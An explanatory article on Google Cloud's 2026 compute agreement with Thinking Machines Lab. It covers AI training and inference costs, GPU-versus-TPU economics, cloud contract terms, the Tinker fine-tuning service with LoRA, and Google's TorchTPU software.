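# Google Cloud's 2026 compute deal with Thinking Machines Lab

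## Renting computing power for AI: the basic terms

On 22 April 2026 Google Cloud, the division of Google that rents out computing power, announced a new agreement with the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, launched the company in February 2025. It had been a Google Cloud customer since 2025 and would use Google's data centres much more under the new agreement, on machines with Nvidia's GB300 chips. Press reports valued the contract at single-digit billions of dollars.

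### What the computing is for

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. A fixed series of calculations combines these weights with the user's text, which is split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The calculations produce a probability for every possible next token. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights, and some have more than a trillion.

Training sets those numbers. The weights start out random. The machines run the model over a stretch of text, compare its predictions with the words that actually came next, calculate the small change to each weight that would have reduced the error, and make those changes. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, two to run the model and four to calculate the changes. A model with 100 billion weights that learns from 10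 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One chip that sustained a thousand trillion operations a second would need 190 years to do this. Ten thousand such chips would need about a week if they never had to wait for each other, but in practice they do. A large model and its working data do not fit in one chip's memory, so the chips constantly exchange results. A lab that trains such models therefore pays for a fast network as well as for chips.

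Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular use, such as answering a bank's customers. It uses the same calculation as the original training, but it usually runs over far less text and costs far less.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing code. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the machines then change the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This takes several kinds of computing power. Generating the attempts means running the model, often at great length, while changing the weights is training. The new weights must then be sent to the machines that generate the next attempts. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026), two Google executives, point out in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* that ordinary processors also calculate the scores and handle the software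 tools the model uses during its attempts.

Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference, or serving. It needs only the two operations per weight per token, but it continues for as long as people use the model, and users notice delay. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out Nvidia's chips, says in its *2025 Annual Report* that it keeps smaller sites close to users for inference and larger ones for training, where a short delay in the connection matters less.

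The split between these uses varies from lab to lab. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to publish its figures in an S-1, the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Even with $16.3 billion of revenue in those six months, it spent about four times as much on making future models as on running its present ones.

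### GPUs and TPUs

Nearly all of this arithmetic consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and most of the multiplications can happen at the same time. A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images for video games. Nvidia's are now the most widely used for AI. A Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is the AI chip that Google designs for itself and rents to cloud customers. It multiplies tables very efficiently but is less useful for most other work.

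The choice between GPUs and TPUs affects where a customer can rent computing power. Nvidia sells to many cloud providers, so a lab that outgrows one of them, or falls out with it, can look for the same GPUs elsewhere. CoreWeave, for instance, also rents out GB300 systems. TPUs have come mainly from Google's own cloud, though this is changing. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI describes a separate company that borrows money to buy racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The racks will stand in data centres that outside developers are building.

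Software matters at least as much. Many AI researchers write their programs in PyTorch, which runs on Nvidia's GPUs through CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. TPU users have more often worked in Google's JAX framework. In April 2026 a version of PyTorch that runs natively on TPUs was still in preview with selected customers, according to Vahdat and Lohmeyer, so a lab with years of GPU code had to expect some rewriting and testing before it could move. The usual argument for TPUs is cost. When Anthropic announced a large order of TPUs in *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services*, Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, attributed the choice to the chips' "strong price-performance and efficiency". Kurian was the seller, but Anthropic had already used TPUs for several years when it placed the order.

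### Why AI companies rent

A cloud provider owns or leases data centres, fills them with computers and rents out computing power over a network. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest. An AI company could build its own data centres and buy its own chips, but few young ones do, mainly because of the cost. In the Anthropic case that Epoch AI studied, the TPU systems alone required roughly $35 billion of debt, and five data centres required another $15.2 billion.

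Lenders did provide that money, and Epoch AI argues on this basis that financing is unlikely to hold back the largest labs in the near term. But the lenders wanted support from richer companies. Broadcom, a chip company that benefits when more TPUs go into service, agreed to cover part of the losses if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest block of protected debt carries 5.75 per cent interest, compared with 8.5 per cent for the unprotected debt, which is also repaid last. Anthropic had annualised revenue of about $9 billion at the end of 2025. A lab with a fraction of that revenue and no such backer would presumably face harder terms, if it found lenders at all.

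Building a data centre also takes time, even for a company with plenty of money. It needs a large grid connection, permits and equipment with long delivery times, and developers who already have these are hard to replace. A tenant can start as soon as the provider has machines ready, and avoids owning them once they are old, because the provider has to find the next user for a five-year-old chip. So far providers have not found this very hard. On CoreWeave's *CRWV Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, managers reported that the average price of the H100, an Nvidia GPU from 2022, ended 2025 within 10 per cent of where it began.

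An AI lab can commit far more money to renting than to buying. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $482 million on its own property and equipment, and at the end of June it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. The drawback of renting is that the provider takes a profit. Google Cloud's margin across everything it sells reached 36.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. A lab that grows large enough has reason to want to keep some of that profit, and Anthropic now plans to set up its own data centres, as Forlini (2026) noted in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

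### How a large contract works

The simplest way to rent is pay-as-you-go, in which the customer takes machines when it needs them, pays for the time and hands them back. But machines may not be available when the customer needs them. By early 2026, for example, CoreWeave had allocated nearly all the capacity it planned to add that year.

Large customers therefore buy reserved capacity, which is a stated amount of computing power that the provider sets aside for one customer over a fixed term. CoreWeave's committed contracts average about five years and are take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays whether or not it uses the machines. Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer who publishes notes on the industry, describes earlier contracts, which averaged four years. Customers rented whole clusters, paying 15 to 25 per cent of the contract's value in advance and the rest monthly. In return, CoreWeave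 guaranteed exclusive access to most of the GPUs, perhaps 95 per cent, in any given month, which left a margin for breakdowns.

Providers insist on take-or-pay contracts because these help them borrow. CoreWeave, for example, buys most of its equipment with loans backed by its customers' promises to pay.

Anthropic's contract with Google shows how strict such terms can be. Citing the S-1, Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic owes a minimum of about $114.5 billion through July 2033, "regardless of actual usage". If it spends less, it must pay the difference, with some exceptions. It can leave only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. An amended filing soon afterwards put the minimum at $121.3 billion. However, Anthropic pays only as Google delivers the capacity, as Sean (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing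 locks in $276B for three clouds*.

Other contracts are much less binding. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total. Either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to a passage from SpaceX's filing reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026). By October the arrangements had grown to as much as $120.5 billion. Zinner found that neither side could cancel during an initial period, which ended in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for another. The SpaceX and Google commitments are therefore close in headline value, but Anthropic could cancel most of its commitment to SpaceX.

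Fixed payments take up a smaller share of a renter's revenue as that revenue grows. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost about twice its revenue. A year later they cost 55 per cent of revenue, largely because revenue had grown faster than the bills for capacity the company had committed to in advance. If sales fell, those bills would take up a larger share, and Kahn points out that many of Anthropic's own customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

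It is unclear how much of this applies to Thinking Machines. Google Cloud's announcement does not state the contract's value, its length or the number of chips, and does not mention a minimum payment, an advance or a right to cancel. A reservation of several years on take-or-pay terms would be normal for a contract of the reported size, but that is an inference from other companies' contracts, and the SpaceX case is a reason to treat it with caution.

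### Dollars, chips, gigawatts and backlog

Companies describe these deals in dollars, chips or gigawatts, and rarely give all three. Anthropic gave all three when it announced its TPU order in October 2025: up to one million TPUs, tens of billions of dollars, and well over a gigawatt of capacity due to come online in 2026.

A gigawatt of compute means enough AI machines to draw one gigawatt of electrical power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A gigawatt is a rate of energy use, so machines drawing that much power continuously for a year would consume 8.76 terawatt-hours. Builders like the measure because grid connections are scarce and because it applies to any make of chip. Anthropic's gigawatt, divided among its million TPUs, comes to somewhat over a kilowatt per chip, including each chip's share of whatever other equipment the company counted.

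Dollar figures, chip counts and gigawatts are hard to convert into one another. A dollar figure depends on the length of the contract and on whether the sum is a minimum or a ceiling, and it may include storage and software. A chip count means little without the chip model, since a new GPU does several times the work of an old one. Gigawatts have the same problem, because newer chips do more work per watt. Power figures also differ in what they cover. Epoch AI's figure of 1.43 gigawatts for the five data centres includes the computing equipment but not the cooling, while other figures cover the whole site. Capacity under contract may also be years from running. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had contracts for about 3.1 gigawatts of power and was using a little over 0.85.

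Backlog is contracted revenue that a cloud provider has not yet earned. The definition varies slightly. For the end of 2025, CoreWeave reported $60.7 billion under the accounting rules and $66.8 billion in what it calls revenue backlog. Alphabet, Google's parent company, excludes contracts that the customer can cancel and those with an original term of a year or less, according to its *FAQs and General Information*. A deal on the SpaceX model might therefore add little or nothing to Google's figure, even if its announced value is large.

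That figure grew from over $460 billion on Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call*, a week after the Thinking Machines announcement, to $514 billion on Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). By the end of September it was $567.7 billion, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. The September figure covers all of Alphabet, though most of it belongs to Google Cloud, and it includes $16.8 billion from a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake. Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue was $30.7 billion, so the backlog equals more than four years of sales at that pace.

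Google cannot collect most of that money until it has built the capacity, and its customers must still be able to pay when the bills arrive. Alphabet's capital spending was $51.4 billion in the third quarter. Even at the top of the reported range, the Thinking Machines contract would make up less than 2 per cent of the September backlog. It would count towards the backlog only if it runs for more than a year and Thinking Machines cannot cancel it.

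## Thinking Machines and its product Tinker, 2025 to early 2026

Thinking Machines was 14 months old when it signed the April 2026 contract. Murati had left OpenAI in September 2024 after six years there. She had led the work on ChatGPT and served as interim chief executive for three days during a boardroom crisis. By the time she announced Thinking Machines in February 2025, she had hired about 30 researchers and engineers from OpenAI, Meta, the French lab Mistral and other competitors. She set it up as a public benefit corporation, a type of American company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit.

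Much of the founding team came from OpenAI. Barret Zoph, the first chief technology officer according to Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab*, had run post-training there. Post-training turns a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions. John Schulman co-founded OpenAI and had since worked briefly at Anthropic. Lilian Weng had been a vice president at OpenAI, and Luke Metz and Andrew Tulloch had also worked there.

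In July 2025 the company raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion in a seed round, a start-up's first large sale of shares to outside investors. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and The American Bazaar lists Nvidia, its rival AMD, Accel, ServiceNow, Cisco and Jane Street among the other investors. Albania, Murati's native country, invested $10 million and had to amend its national budget to do so. Hinchliffe (2025) called the round a record in *Mira Murati's record-breaking $2 billion seed round made the impossible possible*. The investors got little say, because Murati's vote on the board is weighted so that she always has a majority, and the founders' shares carry 100 times the votes of ordinary ones.

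The company had no product yet, so investors had mostly paid for the team, which rivals also wanted. Dataconomy (2025) reported that Meta discussed buying the whole company but never made a firm offer. That summer Meta also offered several researchers large pay packages. All of them declined, according to The Information, and Murati warned her staff not to gloat, since they had not built anything yet. But Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025. Zoph and Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026, so within a year of its launch Thinking Machines had lost three co-founders, including its chief technology officer. Schulman stayed and is now chief scientist.

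### What Tinker does

Thinking Machines launched Tinker on 1 October 2025. Customers use it to fine-tune open-weight models, whose makers have published the weights. At first it supported Meta's Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models. The service began as a free, closed test, and eWeek's *Mira Murati's AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker* names teams at Princeton and Stanford among the first users. The company opened it to everyone in December.

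Anyone can download an open-weight model, but fine-tuning a large one takes many GPUs. Someone has to divide the model among them, synchronize them and restart the work when one fails. With Tinker, Thinking Machines does this work. The customer writes an ordinary Python program, which can run on a laptop without a GPU. The program holds the training data, defines how to score the model's answers and controls the order of the steps. It sends the heavy computation over the internet to the company's GPUs. To switch to another model, the customer changes one name in the program.

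Four requests do most of the work, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker Documentation* introduces them with a toy example, teaching a model Pig Latin. The customer's program prepares seven English phrases with their translations, such as "banana split" and "anana-bay plit-say", and sends them with the request `forward_backward`. The GPUs run the model over the examples and calculate its error:

error = −Σ m × log p

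Here p is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, and m is 1 for tokens of the translation and 0 for tokens of the English phrase, so only the translation counts towards the error. A correct token adds nothing if the model gave it a probability of 100 per cent, and 4.6 if the model gave it 1 per cent. The GPUs then calculate the gradient, a list of how much the error would change for a small change in each trainable number.

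The model does not change until the second request, `optim_step`. The tutorial repeats the two requests six times, then copies the new weights to the machines that generate text and uses `sample` to ask for "coffee break" in Pig Latin. The eight answers printed in the documentation are recognisably Pig Latin but mostly misspelled, which is about the best result that seven training examples can produce. The last request, `save_state`, stores the weights and the running averages kept by the update method, so the customer can resume training later from the same point.

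Reinforcement learning uses the same requests in a different order. The customer's program sends out a batch of problems, and `sample` returns several attempts at each. The program scores each attempt by a rule the customer chooses, then subtracts the average score for that problem. The result, called the advantage, is positive for better-than-average attempts. The program sends the attempts and their advantages back through `forward_backward`, calls `optim_step`, and loads the new weights onto the machines that generate attempts before the next batch.

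The generating machines and the training machines sometimes calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. Tinker's standard method corrects for this by multiplying each token's advantage by the ratio of the two probabilities, p(trainer) / p(sampler).

### LoRA

Tinker does not retrain the whole model. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, usually called an adapter. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For each such matrix W, LoRA uses

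W′ = W + γBA

where W stays fixed, B and A are two thin matrices that training adjusts, and γ is a constant that sets the size of the correction. If W has n rows and n columns, B has n rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. Their product BA then has the same shape as W. The number r is the rank. B starts out filled with zeros, so before training the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

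For example, a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers, and full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. At rank 32, Tinker's default, B and A have 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 numbers each, or 262,144 together, one sixty-fourth as many.

The saving in arithmetic is smaller, because the data must still pass through W. Full fine-tuning takes about 3n² multiplications per token for such a matrix: n² to run the model, n² to carry the error back to earlier layers, and n² to calculate the changes to W. LoRA replaces the last n² with about 6nr, which reduces the total for this matrix to 68 per cent of the full fine-tuning figure. The saving in memory matters more. Full fine-tuning requires storing a gradient and running averages for every weight, often in a more precise format than the weights themselves. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, full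 fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as generating text with the same model, whereas LoRA takes only slightly more than generation.

LoRA also allows customers to share. For an input x, the adapted matrix gives

W′x = Wx + γB(Ax)

Most of the computation is in Wx, which uses the same W for every customer. The machines can therefore put many customers' tokens through W together and add each customer's small correction afterwards. Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A rank-32 adapter for all its layers has roughly 88 million numbers and takes up less than 0.2 gigabytes. A hundred fully fine-tuned versions of the model would take up 1,600 gigabytes, while one shared copy with a hundred adapters would take up about 34.

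Thinking Machines Lab's *Under the Hood* describes how the company runs many customers' jobs together. It assigns each job to a pool of machines that work in lockstep, in rounds that lasted about ten seconds in late 2025. In every round, the pool processes whatever training data its customers have sent and updates their adapters. If one customer sends little data, other customers' work keeps the GPUs busy, and each customer pays only for the computing they use. The drawback is that a tiny request takes as long as a big one. Careless code that waits for the gradient before it requests the update also uses three rounds per step instead of one, so a thousand steps take more than eight hours instead of just under three.

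### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Sharing would be of little use if adapters learned badly, and LoRA had a mixed reputation. Even after Tinker's launch, SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that models trained this way often give worse output than fully fine-tuned ones. Schulman and his colleagues had published their own tests in *LoRA Without Regret* days before the launch. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with both methods, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. For each combination, they tried a range of learning rates, which set how much each update changes the weights, and compared the best results. Without this step, the comparison would have been unfair to LoRA, which needs a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning.

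For ordinary fine-tuning on examples, they used two public datasets, one of instructions and one of worked reasoning. High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning reduced the error along nearly the same curve. Low-rank adapters kept up at first but then learned more slowly, and this happened sooner at lower ranks, probably because a small adapter runs out of capacity to store the information in the data.

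Where the adapters went also mattered. Many earlier users had put them only in the attention layers, the parts of a model that relate tokens to one another. In Llama 3.1 8B, attention-only adapters with 250 million trained parameters did worse than adapters of almost the same size in the other layers, which hold most of the weights. On a set of 10,000 examples, LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning with large batches, where each update covers many examples, and a higher rank did not help. But both methods did best with small batches, which Tinker's shared pools handle well.

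In reinforcement learning on two sets of mathematics problems, rank-1 adapters did as well as full fine-tuning, as far as the noisy scores could show. This is because each attempt yields only one score, or roughly one bit of information. In one experiment the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, which gives at most 320,000 bits, and even a rank-1 adapter for that model has about 3 million numbers to store them in. A longer run with harder problems and a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights gave the same result. All the problems were mathematical, with answers that a program can check, so the results are weaker evidence about tasks with vaguer or richer feedback.

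Thinking Machines had an interest in the outcome because it was about to sell a service that offered only LoRA. But the models and datasets are public, and Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* gives instructions for repeating the experiments with free software. The researchers found that the best learning rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the rate for full fine-tuning, but they could not explain why. Tinker's documentation that autumn, however, recommended 32 times the full fine-tuning rate for a small Llama model and 128 times for a large one.

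The company also acknowledged LoRA's limits. As a rule of thumb, it recommends that an adapter have at least as many parameters as there are tokens in the answers it learns from. Under that rule, a rank of 128, the highest Tinker then supported, would let Llama 3.1 8B learn from around 350 million tokens, which is plenty for a company's own documents or a particular style of answer. The company warns in its documentation that LoRA will do significantly worse on datasets of billions of tokens.

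### What Google Cloud did in 2025

At the launch, The Decoder described Tinker as running on the company's own clusters. This probably meant clusters that Thinking Machines operated but had not bought, because it was already renting from Google. Dataconomy mentioned in July 2025 that the company had an agreement with Google Cloud to power its AI models. Neither Dataconomy nor Google Cloud gives the price or length of that first agreement, or the type or number of chips.

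By April 2026, Thinking Machines was using several Google Cloud services, though it may have adopted some of them after 2025. Google Kubernetes Engine starts programs across large numbers of machines and keeps them running. Cloud Storage holds the files, and Anywhere Cache keeps copies of frequently used data close to the machines that read it. Cluster Director automatically fixes certain technical faults, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud inks AI infrastructure deal with Thinking Machines* (2026).

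The company also uses Spanner, a Google database, for what Google Cloud calls transactional metadata. In SkyRL tx, an open system similar in design to Tinker that Moritz and Griggs describe, a database records every model, saved state and customer request, and also serves as the work queue. If Spanner does a similar job for Tinker, moving to another cloud provider would involve more than finding the same Nvidia GPUs, because Spanner is Google's own product.

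### Why the company needed more computing power

With LoRA, serving an extra customer costs little only if others are training the same model. In SkyRL tx, for example, each engine supports a single base model, however many adapters it carries. Even a model that few customers choose needs machines with all its weights loaded. Tinker soon offered models with more than a trillion weights, according to *Tinker*, the introduction to Thinking Machines Lab's documentation. At two bytes per weight, one copy of such a model takes up more than two terabytes.

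Reinforcement learning takes far more computation than a small dataset suggests. If the small model's 320,000 attempts in the mathematics experiment averaged 1,000 tokens, generating them and training on them would take about four hours on a chip that sustained a thousand trillion operations a second. At 8,192 tokens each, the limit in the longer run, it would take about 35 hours. A larger model would take longer. Real chips would also take longer, because they generate text one token at a time, which leaves much of their arithmetic capacity idle.

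Testing a trained model also takes computing power. The search company Exa used Tinker to train a Qwen model with 4 billion weights to answer questions by searching the web. Thinking Machines reports on its product page, *Tinker*, that the model's accuracy rose from 50.0 to 83.9 per cent, above the 77.4 per cent scored by a Qwen model almost 60 times its size without this training. Each score is based on 200 attempts at each of 200 questions, or 40,000 attempts. Customers share the machines, and Thinking Machines warns them that a request that normally takes a minute can take much longer when the generating machines are busy. It asks them not to resubmit the request, because that only adds to the load.

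Training its own model was a much larger job, and LoRA could not help, because it works by leaving a finished model's weights unchanged and a new model has no finished weights. On the same imaginary chip, fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model with LoRA on 50 million tokens takes about 27 minutes, compared with the 190 years for training a new model with 100 billion weights. The company wanted to do both kinds of work. When it agreed in March 2026 to deploy at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's next systems, Axios (2026), in *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal*, took the agreement as a sign that Murati meant to compete with the largest labs and not only build tools for other companies' models. Google Cloud likewise lists frontier model training among the purposes of the April agreement, while Nvidia mentions Tinker as a use of the same GB300 machines. In July 2026 Thinking Machines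 released its first model, Inkling, which customers could fine-tune on Tinker (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026).

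## How Google came to rent out both its own chips and Nvidia's

When Thinking Machines signed up for Nvidia's chips, Google had been using AI chips of its own design for more than ten years. It had been renting out Nvidia's chips for nine years and its own for eight.

### From internal tool to product

Around 2013, Google researchers wanted to add speech recognition to the company's products. They estimated that if hundreds of millions of people talked to Google for three minutes a day, the company would have to double the number of computers in its data centres, according to *TPU transformation* (Gartenberg, 2024). No chip on the market could meet the demand, so Google designed the TPU and began using it in 2015. The engineers expected to build fewer than 10,000 TPUs but built more than 100,000.

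The first TPU could only run trained models, but the second could also train them. The second chip's designers gave up the last 10 to 20 per cent of possible optimization because they could not predict what models would look like in a few years and feared that a more specialized chip would soon be obsolete.

Google first rented AI chips to cloud customers in February 2017, when it offered Nvidia's K80 GPU in three regions, as Barrus (2017) announced in *GPUs are now available for Google Compute Engine and Cloud Machine Learning*. A few months later Google announced that it would also rent out its own second-generation TPU, and promised to keep offering other hardware, including Nvidia's GPUs. Customers could try the TPUs from February 2018, as Feldman (2018) reported in *TPUs Go Public on Google Cloud*. In 2019 Google began renting out whole pods, groups of more than 1,000 TPUs on a shared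 fast network.

Google still kept most TPUs for its own products until 2022. That year, the cloud division persuaded the company to put it in charge of the group that sells TPUs, according to Reuters' *Google works to erode Nvidia's software advantage with Meta's help* (2025). The division then received far more TPUs to rent out.

### Anthropic's two large orders

On 23 October 2025, Anthropic announced its order for up to a million TPUs, with well over a gigawatt of capacity. Google Cloud (2025) called this the largest expansion of Anthropic's TPU use to date and said the chips would train and serve Claude models.

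A larger order followed on 6 April 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced that it had signed an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPUs, starting in 2027. Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, more than three times the figure at the end of 2025. It called the agreement its most significant commitment to computing power so far, but did not give a price or a number of chips.

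Broadcom, which helps Google develop TPUs and supplies them, was more specific in a securities filing the same day. It put the capacity that Anthropic would receive through Broadcom at about 3.5 gigawatts, as Pattanaik (2026) reported in *Broadcom expands chip deals with Google and Anthropic*. That would be roughly three million TPUs at the power per chip implied by the 2025 order, though newer chips may draw more power. Google Cloud (2026) said that the new capacity would come partly through its cloud services and partly as TPUs supplied through Broadcom, so Google was no longer only renting out its chips.

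Google was also preparing to put TPUs in other customers' buildings. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment*, recorded on 15 April 2026, Kurian explained that trading firms want the chips close to the exchange because even a short delay costs them money, and that national laboratories have too much experimental data to move it all to a cloud provider.

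### The Nvidia machines and OpenAI

Google also kept adding Nvidia's newest chips. In early 2025 it introduced the A4X, a virtual machine that runs on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, each with 72 Blackwell GPUs. Data Center Dynamics reported that Google claimed to be the only cloud provider then offering both the GB200 and the B200, another Blackwell product. The A4X Max, which uses the later GB300 racks, followed on 28 October 2025, five days after the first large Anthropic order. Lohmeyer (2025) wrote in *Expanding our NVIDIA partnership* that it was "now shipping in production" but told interested customers to request preview access, so most probably could not rent it freely at first.

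OpenAI became the best-known user of both kinds of chip. Until January 2025, Microsoft had been the only company to provide OpenAI's data centres. Google and OpenAI discussed a deal for months before concluding it in May, according to Reuters' *OpenAI 'taps Google in unprecedented cloud deal despite AI rivalry'* (2025). The two companies compete directly, and ChatGPT was the biggest threat to Google's search business in years. At the end of June, OpenAI said it was testing TPUs but had no plans to use them at scale.

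According to Nvidia, by April 2026 OpenAI was running some of its most demanding inference, including for ChatGPT, on A4X and A4X Max machines in Google's data centres. If Google had offered only TPUs, it would probably have had to wait for this business or go without it.

### Why Google offers both

Vahdat and Lohmeyer explain the policy by saying that "one size doesn't fit all", because customers have different workloads and requirements. Kurian told Fortune (2025) that 95 per cent of large companies use more than one cloud provider, and that Google therefore lets them combine its chips and models with those of other companies.

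Some of Google's customers need GPUs for work that has little to do with language models. NVIDIA cites Schrödinger, which simulates molecules to find new drugs, and Snap, which processes data from tests of its app.

This explanation fits AI labs less well. Their main work is training and running large models, which Google does on TPUs for Gemini. A lab's existing software usually matters more. A lab whose programs run on Nvidia's GPUs can move to Google Cloud without rewriting them, and Google can then also sell it storage, databases and security services. Kurian told Stratechery that Google earns money from many layers of its technology and does not see a sale to a rival lab as a loss for Gemini.

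Nvidia's chips also carry less risk for Google if a customer leaves. Many companies can use a second-hand GB300 rack, but far fewer have software ready for a TPU. This matters with a young customer such as Thinking Machines, whose future revenue is hard to predict. GPUs can also ease a shortage of TPUs. In April 2025 Alphabet's finance chief said that Google could not meet all its cloud customers' demand, and any TPU that Google rents out is unavailable for Gemini. However, GPUs take up electricity and data-centre space that TPUs could use.

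The main commercial argument for TPUs is that Google does not pay Nvidia's profit on them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disputed the size of this advantage in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 15 April 2026. He said Nvidia's margin is about 70 per cent of the selling price, and that companies such as Broadcom earn about 65 per cent on custom chips. At those margins, a chip that costs $30 to make would sell for $100 from Nvidia and about $86 as a custom chip, so the buyer would save only about 14 per cent.

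Huang has an obvious interest in this argument, and 65 per cent was his own rough estimate. Google does much of the design work itself, so it may not pay such a margin on the full cost of a TPU. At a cost price of $30, the TPU would be the better buy even if it did only a third as much work as Nvidia's chip. The real saving is presumably somewhere between these cases.

Kurian says renting out TPUs lowers their cost further. Use of Google's own chatbot and search engine falls at night, and outside customers can use the chips that would otherwise sit idle. Larger orders also get Google better terms from its suppliers.

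### What it costs a lab to switch

Google's Ironwood TPU, the generation on offer in late 2025, is nearly as fast as the GPU in Nvidia's GB300, so raw speed is not what keeps most labs from using TPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Google deploys new Axion CPUs and seventh-gen Ironwood TPU* compares a pod of 9,216 Ironwood TPUs with a single GB300 rack of 72 GPUs, and the pod is over 100 times as fast. Per chip, the same figures give about 4.6 quadrillion operations a second for Ironwood and 5 quadrillion for the GPU, both at 8-bit precision.

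Software is the larger obstacle. A researcher who uses PyTorch writes instructions such as "multiply these two tables". PyTorch passes each one to a kernel, a small program that carries out the operation on a particular type of chip. Programmers write kernels for Nvidia's GPUs in CUDA or a simpler language such as Triton. On a TPU, a compiler called XLA usually turns a long series of operations into a single program for the chip. Google built much of its own AI software around JAX, which works closely with XLA.

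A lab that moved from GPUs to TPUs could rewrite its PyTorch programs in JAX or use an older bridge called PyTorch/XLA. The bridge collected instructions and ran them later as a group instead of running each one immediately. This could be faster but made errors hard to trace. PyTorch's developers eventually found this default "too confusing" and added a mode closer to ordinary PyTorch. The bridge also required every chip to run exactly the same code. Many PyTorch programs have one process do a little extra work, such as recording results, and the lab had to find and remove such differences.

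Custom kernels are harder to move. Labs write them for operations that standard software handles too slowly, and TPUs cannot run kernels written in CUDA. The lab has to write and tune new ones, usually in Google's Pallas language. Tuning can make a large difference. Huang told Patel that Nvidia's engineers often make a lab's software run 1.5 to 3 times as fast. Suppose a TPU costs 30 per cent less per hour than a GPU, but the lab's untuned code runs at half the speed on it. The same work then costs 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4 times as much on the TPU until the lab tunes its code.

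Some models are a poor fit for TPUs. A model's attention layers work with several short lists of numbers called heads. Many designers give each head 64 numbers, but current TPUs are most efficient with 128 or 256, as Basile, Ko and colleagues (2026) explain in *TorchTPU*. A lab can choose a different size for its next model, but it cannot easily change a model it has already trained. Tinker's customers mostly fine-tune models that other companies designed, so Thinking Machines has to accept those models' dimensions.

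XLA also compiles each program for a particular input size. When the length of a text or the number of requests changes, it may have to compile again, leaving the chip idle. This is a problem for a service such as Tinker, whose customers send batches of different sizes.

Engineers who have spent years with Nvidia's tools also know their faults and how to work around them, and would have to learn this again for TPUs. Marc Boroditsky, chief revenue officer of the cloud provider Nebius, told The Information that the few potential customers who ask him about TPUs are often former Google employees.

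Most of these costs do not grow with the number of chips, but the savings do. A 10 per cent saving is worth $1 billion to a lab that spends $10 billion on computing, and $10 million to one that spends $100 million. This helps explain why a few very large users account for so much of the demand for TPUs. Thinking Machines' multibillion-dollar contract may have been big enough to justify the work. But the company was young and short of time, and it had agreed in March to deploy Nvidia's next systems, so it would have needed software for Nvidia's chips anyway.

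### TorchTPU

Google's answer to the software problem is TorchTPU, which lets PyTorch run on TPUs without JAX or the older bridge. Reuters revealed the project in December 2025 and reported that Meta, where PyTorch originated, was helping. Meta wanted cheaper inference and a stronger position in negotiations with Nvidia. Google publicly described the preview version in April 2026.

Ideally, a customer would only have to replace the word "cuda" with "tpu" in the code that selects the chip. *Running PyTorch natively on Google TPUs* (van Greunen, Basile and Ko, 2026) gives an example in which this means changing three lines of a training program. TorchTPU translates PyTorch's operations into a form that XLA can compile. It can run them one at a time, as PyTorch normally does on a GPU, or automatically combine neighbouring operations into larger ones. For the best speed, the customer can have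 the whole model compiled in advance. TorchTPU also allows different chips to run slightly different code.

The Google and Meta engineers measured these modes on a Llama model with about one billion weights, which is tiny by the standards of a frontier lab. On one TPU, a training step took 2.0 seconds with operations run one at a time, 1.4 with combined operations and 0.85 with the compiled model. In another test, 256 TPUs processed almost 32 times as many batches per second as eight did, which is close to perfect scaling. These results compare TPUs only with other TPUs, so a lab could not tell from them whether switching from GPUs would save money.

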